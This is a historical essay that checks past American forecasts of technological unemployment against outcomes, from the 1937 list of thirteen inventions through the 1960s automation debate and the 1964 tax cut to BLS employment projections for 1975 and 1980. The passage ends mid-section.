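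The war still affected the economy in the late 1940s, because families were spending savings they had built up while there was little to buy. If only this spending had been keeping employment up, high unemployment would have returned when the savings ran out. But in the recession of 1949 the unemployment rate rose only to 5.9 percent, and no year since has come close to the 14.6 percent of 1940. The claim that machines had made mass unemployment permanent was wrong, though this took about ten years to become clear.

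### The thirteen inventions of 1937

In July 1937, President Franklin Roosevelt took a 450,000-word report, *Technological Trends and National Policy*, on a weekend cruise, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*. A subcommittee of the federal National Resources Committee had produced the report. Its director, according to *Innovation Without the Word* (2013), was William Ogburn, a University of Chicago sociologist who had been president of the American Statistical Association and had run President Hoover's survey of social trends.

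Ogburn's group was much less gloomy than Scott. Old Magazine Articles' *Understanding Unemployment*, which summarises a news article of the time, gives the group's view that "inventions create jobs as well as take them away". The group wanted the government to foresee the effects of inventions in time to plan for them, and it singled out thirteen inventions for immediate study. Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937) quotes the forecast that these "may soon be widely used", with effects on society.

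The wording is vague, but the report's figures on earlier inventions can be used to set a deadline. According to the report, nineteen important inventions of 1888 to 1913 took an average of 14 years to go from first practical use to commercial success, and another 12 years to become important. At that rate, an invention already in practical use in 1937 would have become important by 1963. The verdicts below therefore take "widely used" to mean in ordinary use in the United States by about 1963.

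| Invention | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical cotton picker | Harvested most of the crop by 1963 | Right |
| Air conditioning | Common in shops, offices and cinemas; in about one home in eight in 1960 | Right |
| Plastics | In everyday use throughout the economy | Right |
| Photoelectric cell | Ordinary in automatic doors, counters and industrial controls | Right |
| Artificial fibres from cellulose | Rayon was a major textile, though fibres made from oil later overtook it | Right |
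| Synthetic rubber | Wartime factories made it the main kind of rubber used | Right |
| Prefabricated houses | Remained a minority of new houses | Too high |
| Television | In about nine homes in ten | Right |
| Facsimile transmission | Newspapers used it for photographs; offices adopted it widely in the 1980s | Right but late |
| Automobile trailer | Popular for holidays and as cheap housing | Right, but its effects were too high |
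| Gasoline from coal | Germany and South Africa produced it; American drivers kept using oil | Too high |
| Steep-flight aircraft | Helicopters became important to armies and rescuers, not to ordinary travellers | Too high |
| Tray agriculture | Stayed a small specialty | Too high |

Eight of the thirteen inventions were in wide use on time, if the trailer counts. This is a respectable result, but Americans could already buy rayon, plastics and air conditioning in 1937, and a forecaster could have got several of the eight right by assuming that growing sales would keep growing. The failures were mostly inventions that worked but cost too much or suited few people. Germany proved that coal could be turned into gasoline, but Americans had cheap oil. Personal helicopters still seemed a reasonable prospect in the 1950s, when a magazine made a prediction, which Turchin calls "a complete flop",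 of one that would burn kerosene or stove oil.

The list also left out nuclear energy, antibiotics, radar, the jet engine and the electronic computer, which turned out to matter more than much of what it included. Nobody could have been expected to list nuclear power before the discovery of fission in December 1938, but Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in 1929, and Frank Whittle ran a jet engine in England three months before the report came out. The group came close to predicting the computer. According to *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, it was thought that a photoelectric cell joined to a vacuum tube might be able to read and perform mathematical calculations. The first electronic computers, built in the following decade, calculated with vacuum tubes.

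Ogburn's group was less successful at forecasting the consequences of inventions than the inventions themselves. It was right that television would bring a kind of theatre into millions of homes, but films, television and recorded books did not radically change schools, and trailers did not alter how "vast numbers of the people" lived and worked. The group wrote that air conditioning "may or may not" affect southern cities and draw factories to warmer regions within a generation. Both the cities and the factories grew, but this forecast could not have been wrong because it allowed for either outcome.

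### The cotton picker

The group's most serious warning was about the first invention on the list, the mechanical cotton picker. Huge numbers of people in the South picked cotton by hand, many of them Black tenants and sharecroppers, who farmed a landowner's fields in return for part of the crop. The report estimated that a machine might displace millions of them, and Ogburn wrote that its effect on Black Southerners "may be catastrophic". He asked whether the South's surplus labour would flood the cities of the North and West, and whether governments would act in time once the machine was certain to spread.

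The mechanical cotton picker existed by 1936, when the brothers John and Mack Rust showed theirs to a crowd in Mississippi, but it was not ready. International Harvester began mass production of a different model only after the Second World War. Machines picked less than a tenth of the American cotton crop in 1949, about half in 1960 and nearly all of it by 1970. The newspaper summary's forecast of development "in the next few years" was too early, but by 1963 the forecast of adoption had proved right.

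Cotton work in the South declined sharply before there was a commercial picking machine. *An American Dilemma*, the economist Gunnar Myrdal's 1944 study of race in the United States, quotes a prediction that someone would eventually perfect the "ominous machine", at least for flat country. But it also describes a disaster in cotton that had already happened in the 1930s. The harvested area fell from about 43 million acres in 1929 to about 24 million in 1939, as prices collapsed and the federal government paid landowners to plant less. The book estimates that 30 million acres of cotton provided about 255 million days of work, or eight and a half days an acre. At that rate, the South had about 160 million fewer days of cotton work a year in 1939 than in 1929.

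Displaced farm workers had little reason to move to northern cities while the factories there were laying people off. WPA (1939) estimated that 30 million people left the land between 1920 and 1936, but that 21 million moved from cities to farms, which it called a retreat from the industrial labour market.

The war changed that, and about one and a half million more Black Americans left the South than moved to it in the 1940s. Similar numbers followed in the 1950s and 1960s. Fligstein, in *The Transformation of Southern Agriculture and the Migration of Blacks and Whites*, summarises the standard economic account, in which machines pushed workers out of the cotton fields while better-paid jobs in the North and West drew them away. The jobs were probably the stronger cause in the 1940s, because hardly any planters had a mechanical picker yet. Some planters bought one because their workers had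 left. In the 1950s and 1960s the push was stronger, as machines took over the harvest and the families who had stayed lost the work.

In his introduction to *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), Howard Bowen, chairman of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, wrote that farm technology, from the cotton picker to chemical fertilisers, had sent workers rapidly to the cities and contributed to serious urban problems. Black migrants had arrived just when slow growth was increasing the competition for jobs and technology was reducing the semiskilled factory work for which they could qualify. The country had 700,000 fewer factory production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War. In 1963 unemployment was 10.8 percent among nonwhite workers and 5.0 percent among white workers. Discrimination by employers and unions played a large part in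 that difference, so the difference does not measure the effect of the cotton picker.

Ogburn was therefore right to warn of displacement and migration, and nearly right about who would suffer. He was less accurate about the cause, because federal farm policy and wartime jobs moved many people before the machine did. Hardly any of this is visible in the national unemployment rate, which was lower in 1966 than in 1949.

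### Wise's study of forecasts from 1890 to 1940

Ogburn's mixed record was typical of the period. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, collected Americans' predictions from those years about new technologies and their effects, and compared them with what had happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. This standard is generous because it counts predictions that were still on the way at least 36 years later. A review of a well-known 1967 list of predicted inventions, described by Albright (2002), also judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely.

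Wise found at best a weak link between accuracy and general technical knowledge, and none between accuracy and expertise in the particular field. An electrical engineer, for example, was no better at predicting the future of electricity than another forecaster. Experts' knowledge may still have been useful. They may have attempted harder or more specific predictions than laymen did, and a simple count of correct predictions would not reflect that.

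Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. The 1937 list and the Technocrats both fit this pattern. The Technocrats were right that machines would go on saving labour but wrong about how this would affect employment. This pattern is to be expected, since a forecast of effects can go wrong at more steps.

Wise also found no significant difference in accuracy, across the whole collection of forecasts, between people who predicted change and people who predicted that things would stay as they were, although Dankert was more accurate than Scott about unemployment.

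## Warnings of mass unemployment from automation, 1949 to 1966

By 1948 unemployment was low enough to discredit the Technocrats. The next alarm was about machines with sensors and computers. Most earlier machines had replaced physical effort but still needed people to watch and adjust them. The new machines could check and correct their own work, so they might replace those people too.

### What the forecasters expected

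Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had helped to found the theory of automatic machines. In August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, that a critical situation was bound to arise in ten to twenty years, and might come within two if a war drew workers into the army and factories had to replace them. Wiener explained his reasoning in his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He argued that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of a slave, and that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its conditions. In a passage quoted by The American Interest, he concluded that the resulting unemployment would make even the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke".

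The Korean War began ten months after the letter, and unemployment fell to 2.9 percent in 1953, although Wiener may have had a much larger war in mind. In 1969, when the twenty years were up, unemployment was 3.5 percent. The forecast was too high, but people disagree about why. The essay *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* argues that Wiener overlooked ordinary economics, in which workers move to making other products when one product takes less labour. A commenter on the essay replies that Wiener was thinking of machines that could do any job a person of average intelligence could do, more cheaply. Nobody had built such machines by 1969. If the commenter is right, Wiener overestimated how fast machines would improve, and the low unemployment of the 1960s is weak evidence against his economics.

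In *Cybernation*, the social scientist Donald Michael (1962) used that word for the combination of automatic machines and computers. Mattick (1962), a Marxist critic, notes that the forecast covered the next two decades and assumed that the trends of the previous ten years would largely continue. According to Marginal Revolution's *Donald N. Michael on our future cybernation* (2014), Michael expected the few people with a talent for working with the machines to train from childhood, like ballerinas. Some of the rest would do work that needed personal contact. The others would work short hours on public tasks designed by the government and live on public support. In a later book, Michael wrote that within ten to twenty years cybernation would disrupt the whole labour market, "from executives to menials".

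"Disrupt" is too vague to score. If it meant mass unemployment, the year that best supports Michael's forecast is 1982, when unemployment reached 9.7 percent, the highest annual rate since the Depression. But most economists blame the high interest rates the Federal Reserve was using to bring down inflation, and unemployment fell to 5.3 percent by 1989 while computers spread through offices. About 100 million Americans had jobs in 1982, compared with 67 million in 1962.

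The most famous warning is the memorandum that the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent to President Johnson that March. According to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, the memorandum's drafters were W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, the science writer Gerald Piel and the economist Robert Theobald. The chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal were among the signers. The memorandum dealt mainly with cybernation; the other two revolutions were in weapons and human rights.

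The committee argued that most people can buy goods only because they earn wages. If machines produced almost everything with little labour, people without jobs would buy little, and the drop in spending would put others out of work. The committee therefore wanted policies to separate income from work, and expected "unprecedented economic and social disorder" without them. It gave no date for this beyond "the very near future", but some of its narrower claims can be checked against Bureau of Labor Statistics figures.

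| Claim in 1964 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| If cybernation spread through services as expected, private employers would create no significant number of jobs in coming years | They added more than 9 million between 1964 and 1969 | Too low |
| Black unemployment would not drop substantially | The nonwhite rate fell from 9.6% in 1964 to 6.4% in 1969 | Too high |
| More and more people would give up looking for work | The share of adults in the labour force rose from 58.7% in 1964 to 67.1% in 2000, though men's share fell | Too high overall, right for men |

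The claim about private jobs came from a misleading statistic. The committee wrote that private industry's own efforts had produced only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962. In Commentary, the economist Ben Seligman, who also signed the memorandum, broke down what seems to be the same total. Full-time jobs created by industry itself made up 5 percent, or about 200,000, part-time jobs generated by private demand another 14 percent, and government contracts 19 percent. The committee's figure left out the last two groups.

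The committee also expected productivity to grow even faster than the 3.5 percent a year or more that it reported for 1961 to 1963. The evidence for a sudden acceleration was already weakening. In lectures reprinted in the U.S. Congress's *1965 Manpower Report of the President* (1965), the MIT economist Robert Solow pointed out that official statisticians had just cut their estimate of productivity growth for 1959 to 1962 from 3.6 to 2.9 percent a year. *The New York Times* reported the revision five days before the committee wrote to Johnson. Since the 1960s, according to *The American Interest*, productivity growth has generally been 2 percent or less.

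In his own 1964 essay, Seligman forecast that "perhaps in a decade or two" relatively few people would provide the material needs of the many. He proposed to start reducing the workforce at once and to give money to the million or more people unlikely ever to work again. If "material" means physical goods, he was partly right, because farms, mines, building sites and factories employed a shrinking share of workers. But he also wrote that the economy would need far fewer workers overall, whereas the number of employed Americans rose by half between 1964 and 1984.

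### Missing skills or missing demand

These writers were trying to explain a real rise in unemployment. By Solow's figures, it averaged 4 percent from 1947 to 1953 and 5.5 percent from 1954 to 1963, and it was higher even at the peaks of the later booms. Some economists held that the extra unemployment was structural, meaning that the workers without jobs did not match the jobs available, so more spending alone would not employ them. Others, including Solow and the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, blamed too little total spending in the economy.

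Charles Killingsworth of Michigan State University made the best case for the structural view. Between April 1950 and March 1962, unemployment rose among men with twelve years of schooling or less but fell from 2.2 to 1.4 percent among male college graduates. Killingsworth inferred that technology was moving demand towards educated workers. He argued that if the government stimulated the economy, employers would run out of educated workers long before unemployment fell to 4 percent, and this shortage would stop them from expanding and hiring the less educated.

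Solow replied that the choice of dates hid a reversal. Unemployment among graduates fell to 0.6 percent by 1957 and then more than doubled by 1962, while the overall rate rose by less than half. He added that employers can insist on graduates for jobs that do not need them when the labour market is weak, but would have to stop if it strengthened, which would free graduates for other work.

Solow also tested the structural view more broadly. If machines were making certain groups unemployable, unemployment should have become more concentrated in those groups than its general level could explain. National unemployment was about the same in the 1950 and 1960 censuses, but state unemployment rates were closer together in 1960. Another study used the relationship between each occupation's unemployment and the national rate from 1948 to 1957 to predict changes up to 1962. Unemployment rose 0.4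 percentage points more than predicted among unskilled labourers and 0.4 points less among semiskilled workers. Neither result suggests that a large group was becoming unemployable.

Solow admitted that the data were crude. A displaced factory worker who found a few weeks' work in a shop and then lost it would count as an unemployed shop worker. Solow found one trend that fitted the structural view, a slow rise in the number of people out of work for more than half a year. He put the rise at about 120,000 people by the end of 1963, or one in 600 of the labour force.

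The most persuasive evidence came from Denmark, where people had also called unemployment structural in the 1950s. Demand then grew quickly, and unemployment among unskilled workers fell from 13.5 percent in the spring of 1957 to 2.6 percent in the autumn of 1962. Most of them had not been retrained. But Denmark was a small country with a different labour market, and Solow conceded that nobody could be sure what would happen if American demand returned to its 1956 level.

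The structural view had supporters with opposite politics. In The New York Review of Books in August 1965, the sociologist Daniel Bell observed that conservatives used it to argue against government deficits, while Theobald and Seligman used it to argue that the existing economic system could not provide enough jobs. Killingsworth, who belonged to neither camp, supported the government's proposed tax cut but compared it to a ladder with one leg, because he thought the unemployed also needed training and jobs designed for them.

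### The 1964 tax cut as a test

Both sides recorded their forecasts in the autumn of 1963, before the tax cut became law. The Council of Economic Advisers told the Senate that the cut would raise demand to a level consistent with 4 percent unemployment. It also predicted that unemployment would fall most among teenagers, Black workers and the less skilled. Killingsworth forecast a rate perhaps a little below 5 percent, with the largest gains going to workers who were already well off. Seligman compared using a tax cut against hard-core unemployment to "trying to light a match to Antarctica".

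The tax cut took effect in March 1964 and was worth about $14 billion a year, or roughly 2 percent of national output. According to the blog Conversable Economist, unemployment fell from 7.1 percent in May 1961 to 5.0 percent in August 1964 and 3.8 percent in February 1966. More than a third of this decline came before the cut, as the economy recovered from a recession.

The evidence available in April 1965 favoured Killingsworth, as he told the U.S. Congress that month. In the year since the cut, unemployment had fallen only from 5.4 to 4.8 percent. The teenage rate was still 14.5 percent, and the Black rate had risen from 205 to 210 percent of the white rate. Killingsworth mocked the Council for its failed predictions, which also included a 1962 forecast that unemployment would reach 4 percent by the middle of 1963. Garth Mangum, who ran the staff of the new National Commission on Technology,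 Automation, and Economic Progress, told the same hearing that unemployment showed no sign of falling further and was more likely to rise.

It fell almost every month for the rest of the year. The annual rates below, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, show who benefited.

| Year | All workers | White | Nonwhite | Aged 16 to 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 5.7% | 5.0% | 10.8% | 17.2% |
| 1966 | 3.8% | 3.4% | 7.3% | 12.8% |
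| 1969 | 3.5% | 3.1% | 6.4% | 12.2% |

The Council was right about the overall unemployment rate, though it fell later than the Council had hoped. Whether the Council was right about who would gain most depends on the measure. Between 1963 and 1966 the nonwhite rate fell by 3.5 percentage points and the white rate by 1.6, as the Council predicted. Proportionally, both fell by about a third, so Black workers were still twice as likely to be unemployed, and teenagers gained somewhat less than average. Killingsworth was wrong about how far demand could lower unemployment, but right that it would leave the disadvantaged groups about as far behind as before.

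The Vietnam War complicates this result. By July 1965, when Johnson announced that he would send many more troops and double the draft, unemployment had fallen from 5.4 percent before the tax cut to 4.4 percent. That was below Killingsworth's forecast and most of the way to the Council's 4 percent. The rest of the fall came during the military build-up, and nobody can say how much of it the tax cut would have caused in peacetime.

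War spending makes it harder to judge the tax cut, but it leaves the test of the two theories largely intact. Military orders add to demand just as civilian orders do. The structural view held that extra demand would run into a shortage of skilled workers before it reached the unskilled, and military orders did not remove that obstacle. The draft gives the structuralists a stronger defence, since it took young men out of the civilian labour force without anyone creating jobs for them. The armed forces grew by about 440,000 in the year to June 1966. If all those people would otherwise have been unemployed, the unemployment rate that month would have been about 4.4 percent instead of 3.8. Many of them would have had jobs, so the real effect was smaller, though the draft also kept some students in college.

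Retraining cannot explain the fall in unemployment, because only 58,000 workers completed the main federal training programme in 1964. Killingsworth himself put that at 1.5 percent of the unemployed.

Rising prices are a better argument for the structural side. Consumer prices rose by 1.3 percent in 1964, 2.9 percent in 1966 and 5.5 percent in 1969. Employers were competing for scarce workers, much as Killingsworth had warned, though the shortages did not stop them from hiring. Solow had deliberately left inflation out of his definition, under which unemployment was not structural if more demand reduced it. This gives a clear test, but a government that fears inflation may stop stimulating the economy before everyone who could work has a job.

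The Triple Revolution committee's forecast fared worse than Killingsworth's. The committee had calculated that output must grow by $30 billion a year to keep unemployment from rising, and by another $40 to $60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable level, for a total of $100 to $120 billion over two years. Output rose by roughly $100 billion between 1963 and 1965, and unemployment was 4.0 percent in December 1965. The committee's arithmetic was about right, but like the Technocrats in 1932, it had wrongly thought that demand could not grow that much.

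### "Jobs, not work"

Johnson signed the law creating the national commission in August 1964, and it reported in February 1966. Its fourteen members included Reuther, Solow, Bell and Thomas Watson of IBM, who took no part in recommendations about computers because his company sold them. The commission summed up its view by saying that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". In a passage quoted by Conversable Economist, it denied that faster technological progress had caused the high unemployment after the Korean War, which it attributed to demand not keeping up with growth in productivity and the labour force. It said technology helped to determine which workers lost their jobs and where, but demand mattered far more for how many were out of work and for how long.

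The report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress accepted that productivity was growing faster than before the war. In the introduction, the commission's chairman put growth at about 3 percent a year since 1947, compared with 2 percent in the previous 35 years. Bell had already argued that much of this increase came from farming, where productivity rose by 5.7 percent a year between 1947 and 1959, largely because surplus workers left for the cities. In manufacturing, where people expected automatic factories, it rose by only about 2.5 percent a year.

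Bell also had evidence about computers in offices. A survey of ten federal agencies with 1,325,000 employees found that computers had displaced 1,628 people in three years, and that no more than 2 percent of those had lost their jobs. The government was growing, however, so it could move people to other posts more easily than a shrinking company could. Bell wanted public spending on housing, transport and schools to create work. Michael replied in print that such programmes, if large and efficient, might themselves encourage cybernation. He was right that public services would use computers, but they still hired many more teachers and nurses.

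Two members, Solow and Bell, had published the demand explanation before the commission reported, so it was hardly neutral. But the fall in unemployment supports its diagnosis of the years since the Korean War. The members were less complacent than their slogan suggests, and recommended that the government act as employer of last resort and put a floor under family incomes, which was close to what the Triple Revolution committee wanted.

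A sharply critical review of the report, apparently by the economist Wassily Leontief, appeared in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. The reviewer complained that the commission had not explained how to raise demand without higher wages and prices absorbing the effect. He then imagined a commission on the employment of horses in 1907. The number of horses in the United States had grown steadily until then, and they were working shorter hours and eating more oats. Such a commission would have forecast further growth and recommended more spending whenever horses were idle. But tractors and trucks then did the same work more cheaply, and no amount of spending could have kept the horses employed.

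The fable shows that a long rise in employment may not continue. Spending creates jobs for people only while there are tasks that employers would rather give to a person than to a machine. The commission's explanation of the 1950s could be correct and still fail once machines could do nearly everything. The reviewer gave no date for this and thought democratic politics would protect people as it had never protected horses, so the review contains no forecast to score. The review was mainly about how national income would be divided between wages and profits. Workers' share of American business income changed little for three decades after 1966 and has fallen since about 2000, for reasons economists still dispute.

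### Those whom the recovery did not reach

Low national unemployment did little to help towns that had lost their main employer. According to the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, coal mining lost 46 percent of its jobs between 1947 and 1954, and whole communities in Appalachia never recovered. Machines caused only part of this loss. American mines dug about 39 percent less coal in 1954 than in 1947 because customers were changing to oil and gas, and the number of miners per ton fell by little more than a tenth. After 1954 output recovered but employment kept falling, and machines explain much more of that loss. Seligman described how the carmaker Studebaker closed its plants in South Bend, Indiana, in December 1963 with one week's notice, leaving 7,000 people without jobs. Studebaker closed the plants because it could not sell enough cars, but its workers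 needed the same help as people displaced by machines.

In a 1956 book quoted in Akst's *Automation Anxiety*, Bell called the prospect of a jobless population "silly" but warned that many older workers might never find suitable jobs again, and that small areas might become depressed as industries faded or moved. He was right about the kind of harm but underestimated its extent, since the later decline of manufacturing affected much of the Midwest.

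Unemployment rates also miss workers who find new jobs at much lower pay. Solow recognised that such workers had "suffered a major capital loss" and thought a good society would compensate them. Akst cites estimates by the economists Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney that, after inflation, the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 percent between 1969 and 2009. For men who had not finished high school, the fall was 66 percent. These figures overstate the effect of machines, because the period ends in a deep recession, trade also removed factory jobs, and men without a diploma were a much smaller and more disadvantaged group in 2009 than in 1969. Still, earnings fell, as Killingsworth's theory implied, and they continued to fall long after the demand side had won the argument about unemployment.

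The Triple Revolution committee called Black workers the hardest hit, and the figures support this. In 1947 and 1948 their unemployment rate was about 60 percent above the white rate, and by the mid-1950s it was more than double. Killingsworth estimated that the Black rate was three times the white rate if people who had given up looking for work were counted. A lack of skills cannot be the whole explanation, because in October 1963 young nonwhite high school graduates had a higher unemployment rate than white dropouts. Discrimination is the obvious reason, though Killingsworth doubted that it could explain why the gap had widened since the 1940s. Solow cited research that found the gap had stopped widening by about 1955, before most employers had a computer.

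The committee's warning about people leaving the labour force has held up best for men. Akst reports that the proportion of men outside the labour force tripled between 1960 and 2009, to 18 percent. Early retirement accounts for some of this, so the figures for men aged 25 to 54 are a better measure. About 97 percent of them were working or looking for work in 1966, and just under 89 percent in 2017. Researchers have also blamed trade, disability benefits and criminal records for the decline. It took half a century, far slower than the committee had in mind. Millions of women took paid jobs over the same period, so the national totals hid how many men had stopped working.

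## US government employment projections for 1975

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress blamed the unemployment of the late 1950s on weak demand. Congress had also told it to look ten years ahead, so it asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) to project how many workers each industry and occupation would need in 1975. These projections were far more specific than the warnings of mass unemployment.

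### From population to occupations

The 1975 projections were the Bureau's first to use a detailed table of occupations within industries, according to Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*. In outline, the method had five steps:

1. Take the Census Bureau's population forecast for each age group and sex, and multiply it by the share of that group expected to work or look for work. The sum is the labour force.
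2. Subtract the armed forces and an assumed number of unemployed people. The remainder is total civilian employment.
3. Estimate what households, businesses, governments and foreign customers will buy, and trace this demand back through the suppliers. Demand for cars, for instance, creates demand for steel, which creates demand for iron ore.
4. Divide each industry's output by its expected output per worker-hour to find how much labour it needs.
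5. Multiply each industry's employment by the share of its workers in each occupation, and add up the results. If banks employ a million people and 30 percent are tellers, they need 300,000 tellers.

For some industries, the economists replaced steps 3 and 4 with a special study or with equations that related employment to national output, and used whichever figure they thought best.

The method accounts for labour-saving machines at steps 4 and 5, where they raise output per hour and change the mix of occupations, but it fixes the unemployment rate earlier, at step 2. The 1975 projections assumed a rate of 3 percent because the commission had told the Bureau to suppose that the government would not let slow growth of demand return. The method therefore could not have predicted mass unemployment, whatever machines could do. For this reason, the projections cannot settle the argument between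 Killingsworth and Solow, but they can be used to test how well economists foresaw which kinds of work would grow.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics studied technological change in 40 industries that employed 58 percent of nonfarm workers, and published the results in *Technological Trends in Major American Industries* (1966). Its researchers interviewed about 250 officials of companies, unions, trade associations and government agencies, and sent drafts to 453 experts. The researchers wanted to estimate how much labour each innovation would save and how fast it would spread, but they rarely had the data and mostly relied on judgment.

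Government forecasters expected employment in 1970 to be higher than in 1964 in 17 industries, lower in 13, and little changed or uncertain in 10. They correctly predicted growth in construction and trade and decline on the railways, which were among the largest industries. They expected textile mills to lose jobs, but employment there rose from 891,000 to 975,000. They also expected nuclear plants to supply "only a very small fraction" of electricity over the next decade. The share reached about 9 percent in 1975, so this forecast was probably too low.

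### The 1975 figures and the outcome

The table below compares the commission's industry projections with the Bureau's later payroll counts. The last column gives the error of a simpler forecast, in which each industry's employment changes by the same percentage from 1964 to 1975 as it did from 1953 to 1964. A minus sign means the forecast was too low.

| Industry | 1964 (thousands) | Projected 1975 | Actual 1975 | BLS error | Simple trend error |
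|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 633 | 620 | 752 | −17.6% | −38.5% |
| Construction | 3,056 | 4,190 | 3,525 | +18.9% | −0.4% |
| Manufacturing | 17,259 | 19,740 | 18,323 | +7.7% | −7.4% |
| Transport and utilities | 3,947 | 4,425 | 4,542 | −2.6% | −20.0% |
| Trade | 12,132 | 16,150 | 17,060 | −5.3% | −15.8% |
| Finance, insurance, real estate | 2,964 | 3,725 | 4,165 | −10.6% | −0.1% |
| Services | 8,569 | 12,275 | 13,892 | −11.6% | −9.4% |
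| Government | 9,595 | 14,750 | 14,686 | +0.4% | −5.7% |
| Total | 58,156 | 75,875 | 76,945 | −1.4% | −9.6% |

The Bureau projected 12,275,000 employees in services, 1,617,000 (11.6 percent) fewer than the actual 13,892,000. The error is larger when measured against growth. The Bureau expected 3.7 million new service jobs, about 70 percent of the actual increase of 5.3 million.

The Bureau and the simple trend were each closer in four industries. The Bureau's average absolute error was 9.3 percent, against 12.2 percent for the trend. This may overstate the Bureau's advantage, because 1953 was a boom year and a trend that starts in a boom tends to be too low.

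A recession caused the Bureau's largest overestimates. Unemployment averaged 8.5 percent in 1975, and construction and manufacturing employment falls sharply in recessions. In 1973 construction had employed 4.1 million people, close to the projection, and manufacturing 20.2 million, slightly more than projected. The Bureau had said its figures were for a mid-1970s year with full employment, and 1973 fit that description better than 1975.

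The recession explains less of the error in some smaller industries. The Bureau projected 350,000 jobs in leather goods, including shoes, and 1,525,000 in clothing, but the actual numbers were 248,000 and 1,243,000. In its technology bulletin, the Bureau had expected little mechanisation in either footwear or clothing, which was reasonable but did not allow for the growth of imports. Mining, which the Bureau expected to shrink slightly, grew by almost a fifth because the rise in oil prices after 1973 led to more drilling and more demand for coal.

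Shares of total employment give a fairer comparison for occupations than numbers of workers do, because the commission's figures included workers aged 14 and 15 and the 1975 statistics did not.

| Occupation group | 1964 | Projected 1975 | Actual 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical | 12.2% | 14.9% | 15.0% |
| Managers and proprietors | 10.6% | 10.4% | 10.5% |
| Clerical | 15.2% | 16.5% | 17.8% |
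| Sales | 6.3% | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| Craft workers and foremen | 12.8% | 12.8% | 12.9% |
| Operatives (mostly machine operators and drivers) | 18.4% | 16.7% | 15.2% |
| Labourers, except farm and mine | 5.2% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Service workers | 13.2% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Farm workers | 6.3% | 3.9% | 3.5% |

This was a good forecast. Just over 2 percent of workers would have to change groups for the projected distribution to match the actual one, compared with about 6 percent if the Bureau had assumed that the 1964 shares would last. The largest errors were in the two groups most exposed to the new machines. The Bureau expected almost 2 million more operatives in 1975 than in 1964, but their number did not grow. Clerical work grew faster than projected while computers were spreading through offices.

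The commission also used the projections to warn about unemployment among Black workers. It calculated that if nonwhite workers kept the same share of each occupation as in 1964, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate. If they continued to move into better jobs at the recent pace, it would still be about two and a half times the national rate. The actual ratio was 1.6 in 1975 and 1.8 in 1973, so even the lower forecast was too high. The recession still pushed the nonwhite rate to almost 14 percent in 1975.

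### Productivity and women's work

In his introduction to the commission's report, Howard Bowen wrote that output per hour might keep growing by about 3 percent a year, as it had since 1947, or might accelerate. The Triple Revolution committee expected it to accelerate. Output per hour grew by almost 3 percent a year until 1973, then by about 1 percent a year for the rest of the decade. Neither the alarmists nor their critics had predicted the slowdown, and economists still disagree about its causes.

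Bowen expected the labour force to grow by about 1.9 percent a year until 1970 and almost as fast afterwards. It grew by 2.1 percent a year in the late 1960s and 2.5 percent in the early 1970s. The Bureau's projections were too low mainly because far more women took paid jobs than its analysts expected. Fullerton's *How accurate were projections of the 1980 labor force?* shows this for four successive projections. In 1965 the Bureau projected that 40.3 percent of women aged 25 to 34 would be working or looking for work in 1980. It raised the figure to 46.5 percent in 1970, 50.2 percent in 1973 and 57.3 percent in 1976, but the actual figure was 65.3 percent.

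The analysts of 1965 and 1970 thought that women could not easily combine a job with raising children. The 1973 analysts saw that women's employment was rising quickly but did not expect the rise to last. Meanwhile, the birth rate fell below its Depression level, and more mothers of young children took jobs. Fullerton doubts that anyone in 1965 would have found a rise of more than 25 percentage points credible.

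Errors of this size affected the employment projections less than they might have, because other errors offset them. The Bureau's 1970 projections for 1980 put the labour force 5.7 percent too low, but again assumed 3 percent unemployment, when the actual rate was 7.1 percent. Because these two errors nearly cancelled out, projected total employment was only 2.2 percent too low. Carey and Kasunic point out in *Evaluating the 1980 projections of occupational employment* that correcting only one of them would have made the employment projection less accurate.

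The Bureau had earlier declined to extend the upward trend in women's labour force participation, but it later extended the trend too far. In 1989 it projected that 82.4 percent of women aged 25 to 34 would be in the labour force in 2000, up from 72.7 percent in 1988. The rise slowed, and the actual figure was 76.3 percent. These numbers come from *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (Stekler and Thomas, 2005), an outside test of the Bureau's work.

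### Cashiers, bank tellers and telephone operators

Around 1970 many people expected a "cashless society", in which electronic payments would replace notes and coins. The Bureau nevertheless projected many more cashiers and tellers by 1980, but its projections were still much too low.

| Occupation | 1970 | Projected 1980 | Actual 1980 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 847,000 | 1,110,000 | 1,554,000 | −28.6% |
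| Bank tellers | 225,000 | 337,000 | 506,000 | −33.4% |
| Telephone operators | 420,000 | 480,000 | 299,000 | +60.5% |
| Psychologists | 33,200 | 56,000 | 106,000 | −47.2% |

Carey and Kasunic trace the error for tellers mainly to step 4 of the method, because banking grew much faster than the Bureau had expected. The error for telephone operators came from step 5. The Bureau knew that operators were becoming a smaller part of the telephone industry's workforce, but not how fast. In its career guide for 1972–73, the Bureau predicted that the number of operators' jobs would increase slowly, but more than a quarter of them had disappeared by 1980.

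### The Bureau's record from 1970 to 1995

Rosenthal, who was in charge of the projections when he wrote, compared five sets made between 1960 and the mid-1980s. The table gives the errors in the projected number of workers. The 1975 column covers a slightly different version from the commission's, and the 1980 column covers an earlier set than the one Carey and Kasunic studied.

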